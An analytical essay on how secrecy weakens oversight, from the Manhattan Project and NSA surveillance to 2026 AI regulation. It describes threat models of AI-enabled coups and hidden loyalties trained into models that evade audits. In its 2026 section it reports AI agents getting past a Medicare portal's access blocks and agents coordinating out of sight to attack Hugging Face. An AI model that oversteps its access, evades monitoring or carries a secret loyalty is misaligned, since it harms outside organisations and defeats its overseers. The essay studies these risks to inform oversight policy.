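In the United States, Snyder and Strömberg (2008), in *Press Coverage and Political Accountability*, took advantage of an accident of geography. Newspapers sell around cities, while politicians draw the boundaries of congressional districts for quite different reasons, so the two often match badly. In one Missouri district, the main northern paper had 93% of its readers inside the district. The *Kansas City Star*, which people read in the south, had only 18% of its readers there and so had less reason to cover the district's representative. For each area, Snyder and Strömberg calculated

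congruence = the sum, over all papers, of (the paper's share of local sales) × (the share of its readers who live in the district).

If each of those two papers had half the sales in a county, the county's congruence would be about 0.56 (0.5 × 0.93 + 0.5 × 0.18).

A newspaper with all its readers in one district printed about 50 more articles a year on the district's representative than a newspaper with almost none there. Voters in districts that most closely matched their newspapers' readership were 28 percentage points more likely to be able to name a House candidate than voters in districts with the weakest match. Across the whole sample, 31% could name one. The better-informed voters knew no more than others about their senators, so they were probably not just more interested in politics. The pattern also held when redistricting moved a county into a district that its newspapers covered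 either more or less than the old one.

Representatives behaved differently too. At a congruence of 1, they testified at congressional hearings 46% more often than at 0, the gap between the two parties' voting was about 25% smaller, and federal spending per person was about 10% higher. Few districts differ that much, and for a more typical difference of 0.24 (one standard deviation), the same estimates imply about 10% more testimony and 2% more spending. The 10% difference in spending shrank to 3–5% when Snyder and Strömberg used only changes in district boundaries. They regard their evidence on representatives' conduct as weaker than their evidence on voters. Snyder and Strömberg (2010) reported the same pattern in the journal version.

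These two studies show that politicians work harder for people who can watch them, but they don't show that the press stops abuses of power. Research on corruption addresses that question more directly but is harder to interpret. Brad Greenwood and Ted Matherly studied the closure of 65 major American dailies between 1996 and 2018, as Greenwood explains in the Columbia Journalism Review. After a closure, federal corruption charges rose by 6.9% and cases by 7.4%, according to George Mason University (2024), where Greenwood teaches. The 352 online news sites they tracked had no effect.

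Greenwood and Matherly took more charges to mean more corruption. In *How Loud Does the Watchdog Bark*, Usher and Kim-Leffingwell (2024) treat a fall in prosecutions as a warning that corrupt officials may be going uncaught. They studied prosecutions in all 94 federal court districts from 2003 to 2019, according to The Journalist's Resource. Either reading could be right, because the number of prosecutions depends on both how much corruption there is and how often investigators catch it.

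Nieman Reports describes a 2018 finding that local governments pay 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points more to borrow when they lose the news outlets that scrutinise them. An extra 0.1 points adds $650,000 to the cost of an average bond issue. Lenders apparently expect governments to be managed worse when nobody is reporting on them.

All of this research covers cases where reporters could get the facts. Villagers can see a failed harvest, and Congress publishes its votes. A secret programme can stop the process at the first step by keeping reporters from finding out what it is doing.

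### Who knew about the atomic bomb

In 1944 Congress approved $800 million for the atomic bomb, about $12 billion in today's money, under the heading "expediting production". Only seven or eight members knew what the money was for, as Catie Edmondson, a *New York Times* reporter who investigated the vote, explains in Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*.

Two other members came close to finding out. Harry Truman, then a senator investigating waste in the war effort, grew suspicious, and Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, asked him to trust the administration. Albert Engel, a congressman who inspected military sites at his own expense, asked repeatedly to see the plant at Oak Ridge before President Roosevelt agreed. Edmondson read the floor debates on the bill and found no real argument about its contents.

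The project was slightly less secret than that suggests. Patterson (1945), Stimson's deputy, wrote in a memo before the bomb was public that officials had mentioned the project "in a general way" to a House subcommittee in secret sessions. Members had also heard a good deal about it from constituents, which is unsurprising given that about 130,000 people worked on it at its peak, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. But a legislator who has heard a rumour of a huge secret plant cannot judge whether the country should make what is being built there.

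Soviet intelligence learned of British and American talk of a bomb in September 1941, more than two years before Congress voted the $800 million, according to OSTI's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project* (1995), a US Department of Energy history. Klaus Fuchs, Theodore Hall and David Greenglass later passed on secrets from the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, each unaware that the others were doing the same. The secrecy itself also alerted a young Soviet physicist, Georgii Flerov, who noticed that British and American scientists had almost stopped publishing on nuclear fission and wrote to warn Stalin in April 1942.

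Secrecy worked against Germany and Japan, whose spies never got inside the project, but only partly against the Soviet Union. OSTI estimates that espionage brought the Soviet bomb forward by at least 12 to 18 months. The first Soviet test came 49 months after the first American one, so without the spies the gap might have been 61 to 67 months. On these figures, espionage shortened the American lead by about a fifth to a quarter.

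Briefing more legislators would also have risked a leak. Sam Rayburn, the Speaker of the House, once found one of the few informed members talking to a reporter, who had apparently just heard the secret. Rayburn told the reporter that a good American would not write about it, and the reporter didn't. In peacetime, or with a less cooperative reporter, the story might have run.

Most members of Congress would probably have voted for the bomb in 1944 if they had known about it, with Germany still fighting. But neither they nor the voters who re-elected Roosevelt that November could discuss how the country should use it. Only insiders could object, and some did. In June 1945 a group of scientists in Chicago, led by James Franck, urged the government to demonstrate the bomb on an uninhabited area before using it in war, and the physicist Niels Bohr had already pleaded for openness towards Moscow.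 The public learned of the bomb when Truman announced that the United States had dropped one on Hiroshima.

Debate began almost at once. According to Atomic Archive, the administration backed a bill in October 1945 to give a new atomic commission sweeping powers, and many of the project's scientists complained about it. Congress passed a different law in 1946, which put civilians in charge and set up a joint congressional committee to oversee them. The public could influence the control of atomic energy in peacetime, but the debate came too late to affect the decision to use the bomb.

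### Abuses that stayed hidden

Secrecy about the bomb protected people who were doing wrong. Between April 1945 and July 1947, doctors working with the Manhattan Project and its successor injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium without properly asking for their consent. They wanted to know how fast the body gets rid of plutonium so that they could set safety limits for workers. In 1947 an official of the Atomic Energy Commission told staff to withhold any document about human experiments that might turn public opinion against the commission or lead to lawsuits.

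A congressional subcommittee described the injections in a 1986 report, but it did not name the patients and few people noticed. The next year Eileen Welsome, a reporter in New Mexico, found a footnote about the experiment. She spent years working out who the patients were, and the *Albuquerque Tribune* published their stories in November 1993. Elmer Allen, the last patient injected, had died in 1991. Soon after the stories appeared, the energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, began opening the records. President Clinton appointed a committee to investigate human radiation experiments and apologised for them in 1995. The government later paid compensation to some of the families.

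The names of these patients would not have helped a rival build a bomb. Once a programme has a good reason to keep some things secret, its officials can also classify information that would merely embarrass them, and outsiders cannot easily tell the two kinds of secret apart.

The Church Committee found similar behaviour in the intelligence agencies. The Senate set it up under Frank Church in January 1975, a month after Seymour Hersh reported in the *New York Times* that the CIA had spied on American dissidents. Unlike a newspaper, the committee could demand documents and testimony. It found that the National Security Agency (NSA) and its predecessors had been collecting copies of international telegrams from American companies since 1945. It also examined COINTELPRO, a programme under which the FBI had secretly disrupted political groups since 1956. As part of the programme, the FBI sent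 Martin Luther King an anonymous letter that seemed to urge him to kill himself. Activists had exposed COINTELPRO in March 1971 by burgling an FBI office in Pennsylvania and posting the files to newspapers.

Both houses of Congress responded by creating permanent intelligence committees. In 1978 Congress also required the government to get warrants from a special court before wiretapping people in the United States for foreign intelligence.

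The committee had less success with MKULTRA, a CIA programme that gave drugs to people who often did not know they were part of an experiment. Richard Helms, the agency's director, had ordered staff to destroy the programme's files in 1973. Some financial records survived because they were stored elsewhere, and were found in 1977. Drexler wanted to destroy records for a better reason, but future investigators would have the same trouble. His plan would be safer if the developers destroyed only the designs and kept a full record of orders, tests and accidents.

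The surveillance reforms of 1978 did not prevent the next large secret programme. In October 2001 the NSA began collecting Americans' phone records in bulk, showing who called whom and when. *USA Today* reported this in 2006, but officials would not confirm it. Courts could do little to scrutinise such programmes. In February 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a related one because the plaintiffs could not show that the government was likely to monitor them.

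In June 2013 *The Guardian* published a secret court order leaked by Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA). The order required the phone company Verizon to give the NSA its customers' call records every day. Its publication allowed Verizon's customers to prove that the government had their records. In May 2015 an appeals court ruled that Congress had never authorised the programme. Congress replaced it with a narrower one, and bulk collection ended that November. Snowden had also taken many documents about spying on foreign governments, and American officials said their release did serious damage. He has lived in Russia since 2013 to avoid prosecution.

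### Can a government stop the presses?

A newspaper that obtains a secret may still have to fight the government in court. In 1971 Daniel Ellsberg, a military analyst, gave the *New York Times* most of the Pentagon Papers, a secret 7,000-page history of American decisions on Vietnam. He had first offered them to senators, who would not release them. The papers showed that the United States had been running covert raids on North Vietnam since early 1964. Congress did not know this when it voted that August to let President Johnson use force there.

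The Nixon administration won a temporary order that stopped the *Times* after three instalments. On 30 June 1971, 15 days later, the Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three that the government had not justified such a restraint. American troops stayed in Vietnam until 1973, but the ruling made it very hard for an American government to block a story in advance just by calling it a threat to national security.

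Eight years later the government tried again, this time against *The Progressive*, a small political magazine. Howard Morland, a journalist with little scientific training, had worked out the basic design of the hydrogen bomb from published sources and interviews. Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam had devised that design in 1951, and the government had kept it secret for 28 years. Morland wanted to show that this secrecy mainly kept citizens out of the debate over nuclear weapons.

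A federal judge in Wisconsin blocked the article in March 1979. He thought wrongly allowing publication could contribute to nuclear war, while wrongly blocking it would only delay an article. In September, a newspaper in Madison printed a letter from another amateur, Charles Hansen, that contained much of the same information. The government dropped its case, and *The Progressive* published the article in November. No higher court ever ruled on whether the judge had been right.

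The Pentagon Papers gave citizens evidence that their leaders had misled them. The case for publishing Morland's article is weaker, because it explained a mechanism that people didn't need to understand to argue about arms policy. But the judge's order achieved little, because an amateur could work out the secret from public science. Secrecy about methods lasts longer when a rival also needs something hard to get, such as enriched uranium or large numbers of advanced chips.

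### Why delay matters more when technology moves fast

The secrets in this table all came out in the end, but the delays ranged from 3 years to 48.

| What was secret | Began | Public learned of it | Delay | Who revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 1942 | 1945 | 3 years | The US government |
| Raids on North Vietnam | 1964 | 1971 | 7 years | Ellsberg and the *New York Times* |
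| Bulk collection of phone records | 2001 | 2013 | 12 years | Snowden and *The Guardian* |
| COINTELPRO | 1956 | 1971 | 15 years | Burglars and newspapers |
| Collection of telegrams | 1945 | 1975 | 30 years | Congress and the press |
| Plutonium injections | 1945 | 1993 | 48 years | Welsome |

These dates depend partly on what counts as public knowledge. The delay for phone records would fall to five years if the first press report counted, and the delay for the plutonium injections would fall to 41 years if the 1986 congressional report did.

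With a slow-moving technology, exposing an abuse late can still end it, lead to compensation for some victims and deter other officials. Late exposure does much less if the abuse has already given those responsible lasting power. A government that had used AI or molecular manufacturing to gain control of the courts and elections would have little to fear from press exposure.

Faster technology also makes scrutiny a weaker deterrent. Suppose reporters have a 5% chance each year of uncovering a particular abuse. If an official needs four years to carry it out, his risk of being exposed before he finishes is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. If the technology lets him finish in one year, the risk is only 5%. Reporters would have to be almost four times as likely to uncover the abuse each year to restore the original risk.

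None of the secrets in the table became public within 24 months, which is the longest American lead in AI that Anthropic hopes for. The collection of phone records continued for almost two and a half years after the public learned of it.

Exposure can be much quicker. American soldiers abused prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq in late 2003. A fellow soldier, Joseph Darby, handed photographs to army investigators in January 2004, and CBS broadcast some of them in April. Many low-ranking people had seen what was happening, and the pictures were easy to copy and hard to explain away. Programmes like the plutonium injections involved few people, most of whom believed in the work. A programme that used AI for most of its work might need even fewer people, leaving fewer who could report abuse.

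The table is also a biased sample. It leaves out undiscovered abuses, which would make the record look worse, and abuses that officials never attempted for fear of exposure, which would make it look better. Neither omission gives much reason to think that the press alone could catch an abuse within a few months. Someone has to be able to look inside the programme while the work is going on, which laws on AI whistleblowers and audits are meant to allow.

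### Letting some people in

One way to shorten the delay is to tell a few elected representatives. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 required the Atomic Energy Commission to keep the joint congressional committee "fully and currently informed". The committee had real power, but it became one of the strongest supporters of nuclear weapons and wanted the commission to build more of them, faster. Legislators who choose to oversee a secret programme often support it already, and nobody outside the committee can challenge what they are told.

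Legislators briefed on a secret programme may lack the knowledge to judge it. In 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller attended a briefing on a secret NSA surveillance programme. He wrote to Vice President Cheney that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer, and that the rules prevented him from consulting anyone who was. He kept a copy of the letter in a sealed envelope and could later use it to prove he had objected, but the letter did not change the programme.

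Ron Wyden, a member of the Senate intelligence committee, knew that the NSA was collecting phone records and thought it was wrong. In 2011 he warned the Senate that Americans would be stunned to learn how the government was interpreting the law, but he could not reveal what that interpretation was. At a public hearing in March 2013, he asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected data on millions of Americans. Clapper said it did not, or "not wittingly". Wyden knew the answer was false, but the public found out only when Snowden's documents appeared three months later.

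The US Constitution protects members of Congress from prosecution for what they say in Congress. Senator Mike Gravel relied on this in 1971 when he read from the Pentagon Papers at a subcommittee meeting. But a member who reveals secrets may lose access to classified information and face punishment by colleagues. Oversight by cleared legislators would be stronger if they had expert staff and a way to object publicly without describing the technology.

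Inspectors general investigate their own agencies and report to both the agency's head and Congress. They can see technical details that newspapers can't. The CIA's inspector general, John Helgerson, began examining the agency's interrogation of terrorism suspects in January 2003, within months of its start. By May 2004 he had found that interrogators had gone beyond what government lawyers had approved. That was far quicker than most of the exposures in the table. But the public couldn't read a version that revealed much of this until 2009, and even that version was heavily censored and released under pressure from a lawsuit.

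Inspectors also need protection from the people they inspect. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law requires. A federal judge later found that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them.

A government can also publish a programme's purpose and rules while keeping its methods secret. In 2010 the United States disclosed that it had 5,113 nuclear warheads in its stockpile. Citizens could then debate whether it needed that many, and the disclosure didn't help anyone build one. Publishing rules is less useful if officials can reinterpret them in secret. The law that the US government used to justify collecting phone records was public, but a secret court had decided that "relevant" records could include almost everybody's. Since 2015 the government has had to publish that court's most important rulings,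 or at least summaries of them.

The Smyth Report was an early attempt to balance secrecy with public accountability. The US government published it on 12 August 1945, six days after Hiroshima, to give the public a general account of the Manhattan Project without revealing how to make a bomb. Americans could at last see what they had paid for and how the work had been organised. The Soviet government had the report translated and printed tens of thousands of copies. Soviet scientists already knew much more through espionage, but the report also showed every other country which methods of making bomb material the Americans had found worth using on a huge scale.

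## Who can see inside AI development today, and could they stop an abuse?

After Hiroshima, the US government chose how much to tell the public about the atomic bomb. Private companies usually make that choice for frontier AI, because they build and test the systems and are often the only users of the newest ones. Since the start of 2026, a few laws and promises have given outsiders a partial view. Drexler's strategy depends on that view revealing an abuse of power early enough for someone to stop it.

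### How a small group could take power

The most serious abuse would be a coup in which a few people use AI to seize control of a state. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar analyse this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), a podcast interview about the paper, Davidson starts by explaining that a coup without AI needs soldiers to occupy buildings and officials to keep the ministries running, and any of them may refuse or warn somebody.

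In December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops into the National Assembly. The commander of the special forces later testified that Yoon ordered him to drag lawmakers out of the building and that he did not carry out the order. The lawmakers voted to end martial law, which lasted about six hours.

As Drexler and Amodei feared, a leader with enough AI could do without most of these helpers. Suppose each person in a plot has a 2% chance of refusing or reporting it, whatever the others do. With 100 people, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. With five, it is about 10%. Real plotters choose people they trust, so the true figures would be lower, but the risk of exposure would still fall as the group shrank.

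Davidson and colleagues describe three routes to such a coup. In one, a head of government demands AI systems that are loyal to him personally. Military AI has to take orders from someone, and a president could insist that it obey him even when he breaks the law. He could openly justify this as respect for the chain of command. Once such systems did enough of the army's work, he would no longer need soldiers to cooperate.

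Someone at an AI company could give its models a hidden loyalty, so that they would serve one person while behaving normally in tests and daily use. If the armed forces and ministries bought these models, that person would have an agent in each of them. A model that helped train its successors could also pass the loyalty on to them.

Auditors might well miss a secret loyalty trained into an AI model. For *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), researchers trained models of three sizes to have one, then tested whether auditors could detect it without looking inside the models. The auditors were given five levels of information and access. Knowing whom a model might be serving helped, but the detection rate stayed low. Checking the training data worked much better and reliably identified the samples that had planted the loyalty. Auditors may therefore need to see the training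 data, which companies guard closely and which anyone planning an abuse might control.

The remaining route is exclusive access to very capable AI. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a hypothetical company executive who, with a few trusted researchers, gets unrestricted use of the company's next model. The model could give them intelligence analysis and cyberweapons usually associated with states, without the democratic checks that limit some states. Rules that apply only when a company releases a model would not help, because this group would not need to release it.

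All three routes depend on AI that can do the work of most of the people a coup needs, and no government has yet handed that much work to AI. AI could also make coups harder. Developers can train models to refuse illegal orders, as Davidson and colleagues recommend, and an army that relied on such models might be harder to misuse than one made up of soldiers, some of whom would obey. But outsiders would need a way to check that developers had trained their models this way and that nobody had kept an unrestricted version.

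### What state laws let outsiders see

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first American state law on frontier AI. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new model when they release it. They may redact trade secrets and security details, but must keep the full version for five years, so a later investigator could read it.

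State officials see a little more than the public. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large developer to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risks from using its own models internally. The developer must send these summaries every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. This provision comes closest to addressing exclusive access, but the state sees only the company's summary and must keep it confidential.

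Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition covers four kinds of event:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
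- a catastrophic risk, meaning a danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion of damage in one incident, materialises and does harm;
- a model deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

A bloodless seizure of power might never meet this definition of catastrophic risk, which covers only cases where a model gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escapes control. A model that followed a plotter's instructions might do none of these. The definition also excludes lawful activity by the federal government.

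The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes that California may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor and the federal government. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so journalists cannot use it to get them. From 2027 the state's emergency office must publish an annual summary that does not identify companies.

Employees can tell officials what a company leaves out. SB 53 bars developers from punishing covered employees, or silencing them by contract, when they report a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or someone in the company with the power to act. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel. But the law covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, and it does not protect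 anyone who goes to a newspaper. An engineer who found a hidden loyalty in a model while fixing something else would have to rely on general employment law.

Brookings notes that the attorney general can impose civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation under SB 53. The law does not allow any official to order a company to stop using a model.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires the same safety plans and model reports as California, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. But developers will have only 72 hours to report a critical safety incident after determining that one has happened, as the law firm Fisher Phillips explains. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will receive the reports. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) adds that the office can write its own rules, so it may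 be able to adapt faster than a legislature.

The original New York bill would have let more people see inside AI development. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* lists two further requirements in that bill, a third-party review of each safety plan and a ban on firing employees who flag risks. The final law follows California's approach, which requires a developer to describe how it uses outside assessors.

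Illinois' SB 315 will introduce audits from 2028. An auditor with access to a company's records can compare them with its published promises, which an official who sees only the company's own summary cannot do.

In June 2026, a Republican and a Democrat in the House of Representatives published a draft federal bill that would have licensed auditors check the largest AI developers every six months, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The auditors would have full access to the developers' records, staff and systems. Companies that failed to comply could pay up to $1 million per violation per day. But for three years, states would lose the power to regulate how companies build AI.

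The White House has already put pressure on the state laws. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) describes an executive order that directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws the administration considered onerous. By June 2026 that effort had stalled in the courts.

Congress may soon investigate AI companies itself. Democrats won both houses in November 2026 and have promised investigations, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). From January, their committees will be able to demand documents and testimony, as the Church Committee did in 1975. At the start of December, it was unclear what kind of AI law they would try to pass.

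### Europe's powers and Washington's promises

The European Commission has much stronger legal powers than any American state. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents from a company and, if those are not enough, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to test it. This can include access to source code if necessary. The Commission can also order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market.

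The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, that is up to $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation. Developers of the most capable models must report serious incidents without undue delay, and EU law now protects employees who report breaches of the Act.

The EU's AI Act exempts AI that serves only military, defence or national security purposes, and its rules mostly apply to models that companies put on the European market. An American company that used its best model only internally could largely avoid oversight by the European Commission, and so could a government that used a model only for its army.

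The US federal government relies mainly on promises. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. Trump called the approach "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). In June he had ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models before release.

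Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes the four layers of control in the agreement. Companies monitor their models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, and an internal team checks that the monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator checks the monitoring again, and an independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, but the accord does not specify a common auditor or test method.

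Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the deal and asks who audits the auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI assessments, so it could gain from stricter rules on who may do them. But the worry is reasonable, because a company that chooses and pays its auditor can choose a lenient one. A board committee also offers little protection against a coup if its members are loyal to the executive planning it.

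Outside evaluators who work within a company could see more. In September Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding such evaluators, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would match the commitment. The evaluators could watch a model during training and internal use, long before its release, when they would have the best chance of catching a hidden loyalty or a group with exclusive access. But no law requires either company to let them in. Unless their contracts say otherwise, a company can limit what they see or send them away. They would need the right to say publicly if that happened.

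### How disclosure worked in 2026

In 2026, AI models from several companies broke into other organisations' computers. The companies said they had not intended this, so they probably had less to hide than people planning an abuse would. Even so, outsiders often learned about the break-ins late.

Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending in an internal test when a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, blocked its access to some information. The agent found a way past the blocks. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the agent saw aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records.

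Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the next three months from emails and text messages that the Australian government later released:

- OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, during a review of billions of agent runs.
- OpenAI told the government on 10 September, 29 days later, in an email to a mailbox for security tips from the public.
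- The prime minister's office heard on 19 September, after another 9 days.
- Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public on 24 September, after another 5 days.

OpenAI said it spent the time between discovering the breach and reporting it "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Albanese also wanted to know why the government's own systems had not detected the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

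The government was slow as well. Nobody in the agency that runs Medicare noticed OpenAI's email for almost 36 hours. After confirming the breach, staff worried that OpenAI would announce it before ministers were ready, and the agency's head of cybersecurity planned to ask the company to agree to publish nothing without mutual consent. Australians know this because Senator Fatima Payman asked for the documents, and the minister released them on 23 November.

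California's law would probably not have required OpenAI to report the breach. Nobody was hurt, the damage was far less than $1 billion, and the agent got round the portal's controls rather than deceiving OpenAI. If the breach had counted, the deadline would have been 27 August under California's 15-day rule and 15 August under New York's 72-hour rule. Both dates are earlier than 10 September, but the report would have gone to an American state, not to Australia. These deadlines also start only when a company knows about an incident, and OpenAI took 54 of the 83 days to find this one.

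The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, became public much faster because the victim noticed it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July during a cybersecurity test, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to its technical report, OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

On 26 August, the same day as OpenAI, the outside research groups METR and Redwood Research published reports on the attack. METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of the agents had joined the attack. Hugging Face could see that someone had broken in, but learning how the agents had organised themselves required access to their messages and reasoning.

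Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, some as early as April, as the Anadolu Agency reported.

| What the public learned | When it happened | When it became public | Delay | Who brought it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone had attacked Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 16 July | 3–5 days | Hugging Face |
| How the agents had organised that attack | 11–13 July | 26 August | 44–46 days | METR, Redwood and OpenAI |
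| An OpenAI agent had breached the Medicare portal | 19 June | 24 September | 97 days | Albanese, after OpenAI's email |
| Anthropic's models had broken into three organisations | From April | 30 July | 3–4 months for the earliest | Anthropic |

Google confirmed break-ins by one of its models only after the *Wall Street Journal* had reported them. Drexler hoped a free press would apply this kind of pressure. The case also shows that a company may not disclose such incidents voluntarily.

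OpenAI has since promised to be quicker. News reports in September, quoted in an Australian official's email, said it would publish incidents within six business days if they were ready for disclosure, and within 12 if they needed a minor investigation.

These delays are far shorter than the years or decades that governments hid the plutonium injections and the bulk collection of phone records. But every break-in had a victim outside the company who might find traces and complain. A hidden loyalty might leave no traces until its owner used it, and a group using a private model to plan a coup would have no outside victim until it acted.

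### Should a company refuse its own government?

In the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, a company tried to restrain a government. Anthropic had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, and its terms prohibited using its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon wanted to be free to use them for any lawful purpose.

Talks broke down in February 2026. Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk. According to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*, the government had historically used that label for foreign adversaries. The designation also directed military contractors to cut commercial ties with the company.

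According to TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'*, Anthropic argued that today's models are not reliable enough to make lethal decisions safely, and it worried about what AI surveillance would do to civil life. Its supporters can add that "any lawful purpose" is a weak limit because many laws predate machines that can read everyone's messages. The argument about coups also supports Anthropic's position, because if AI replaces the soldiers and analysts who might have refused an order, limits built into the AI may be the closest substitute for their consciences.

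The Pentagon replied that private companies should not dictate how the American military operates. Voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's chief executive. A commander also needs to know that a system will work in an emergency, whatever its supplier's views on policy.

Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the designation temporarily in March and permanently on 27 August. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it in public, and wrote that national security is "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". According to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*, she doubted that officials really feared sabotage, partly because Anthropic had no backdoor access to models running in national security systems and partly because Hegseth had proposed forcing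 the company to supply its technology only days before the designation.

The other case, in Washington, concerned a separate designation under a different rule. On 25 September an appeals court ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude, and the majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would use the same power to stop Claude from doing authorised military work. The majority did not doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" or dispute Lin's conclusions. Under the ruling, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department, but other federal agencies can still use it. Anthropic said it was considering a further appeal.

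A company's refusal is a fairly weak check, because the government can buy from a competitor that accepts its terms. A refusal can also take a long time to have any practical effect. In late March, the military was still using Claude in its bombing campaign in Iran, according to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*.

This check could also become dangerous. A company that can build limits into the AI an army depends on could also build in a hidden loyalty, so the judges' worry about Anthropic resembles Davidson's worry about AI companies in general. Publicly disclosed limits are much safer than secret ones in this respect, because the government can decline the product and voters can argue about the terms. Congress could also write limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons into law, which would bind the Pentagon whichever company it bought from.

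## What happened when governments tried to share control of nuclear technology?

Courts, auditors and newspapers can restrain a government or a company at home. Drexler's strategy also needs cooperation between governments, which answer to no common authority. The United States tried to cooperate on the atomic bomb twice, first with Britain, its closest ally, and then with the Soviet Union, its main rival. The partnership with Britain broke down in 1946 and took 12 years to repair. The talks with the Soviet Union produced no agreement.

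### A partnership between allies

In 1941 British scientists were ahead of the Americans in nuclear research. When Roosevelt suggested working together that autumn, the British were slow to answer. A year later the Americans had overtaken them and begun to hold information back, and Churchill spent the first half of 1943 trying to get them to share it again.

He succeeded that August, when he and Roosevelt signed the Quebec Agreement. Under it, neither country would use the bomb against the other, or use it against anyone else or tell anyone else about it without the other's consent. British scientists then joined the Manhattan Project. In September 1944, at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, New York, the two leaders signed a short memorandum promising full collaboration after the war.

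Congress knew nothing about these promises. After Roosevelt died in April 1945, officials could not find the American copy of the Hyde Park memorandum, which had ended up among naval papers. That November Truman agreed in principle with the prime ministers of Britain and Canada on "full and effective cooperation". But when the British asked for more help in April 1946, Truman replied that the phrase covered only basic science, so the United States would not help them build production plants.

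*The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for Congress, says that he refused mainly because the two governments could not have kept such an arrangement secret under the United Nations Charter, and public talks on international control of atomic energy were about to begin. The effort to negotiate with a rival therefore helped to wreck the deal with an ally.

In August 1946 the Atomic Energy Act, known as the McMahon Act, made sharing nuclear information with Britain illegal. Congress had recently learned that a British physicist, Alan Nunn May, had passed secrets to the Soviet Union. It did not know about the Quebec Agreement, a promise to Britain that had been kept secret from legislators. By Churchill's account, Senator Brien McMahon later told him that there would have been no such act if Congress had seen the agreement.

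A few British ministers decided in January 1947 to build a bomb. Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, resented the way his American counterpart talked down to him and wanted a bomb with a "bloody Union Jack on top of it". When Churchill returned to power in 1951, he was surprised to find that the previous government had spent close to £100 million on the project without Parliament noticing. Britain tested its bomb off the Australian coast in October 1952, three years after the Soviet Union tested one.

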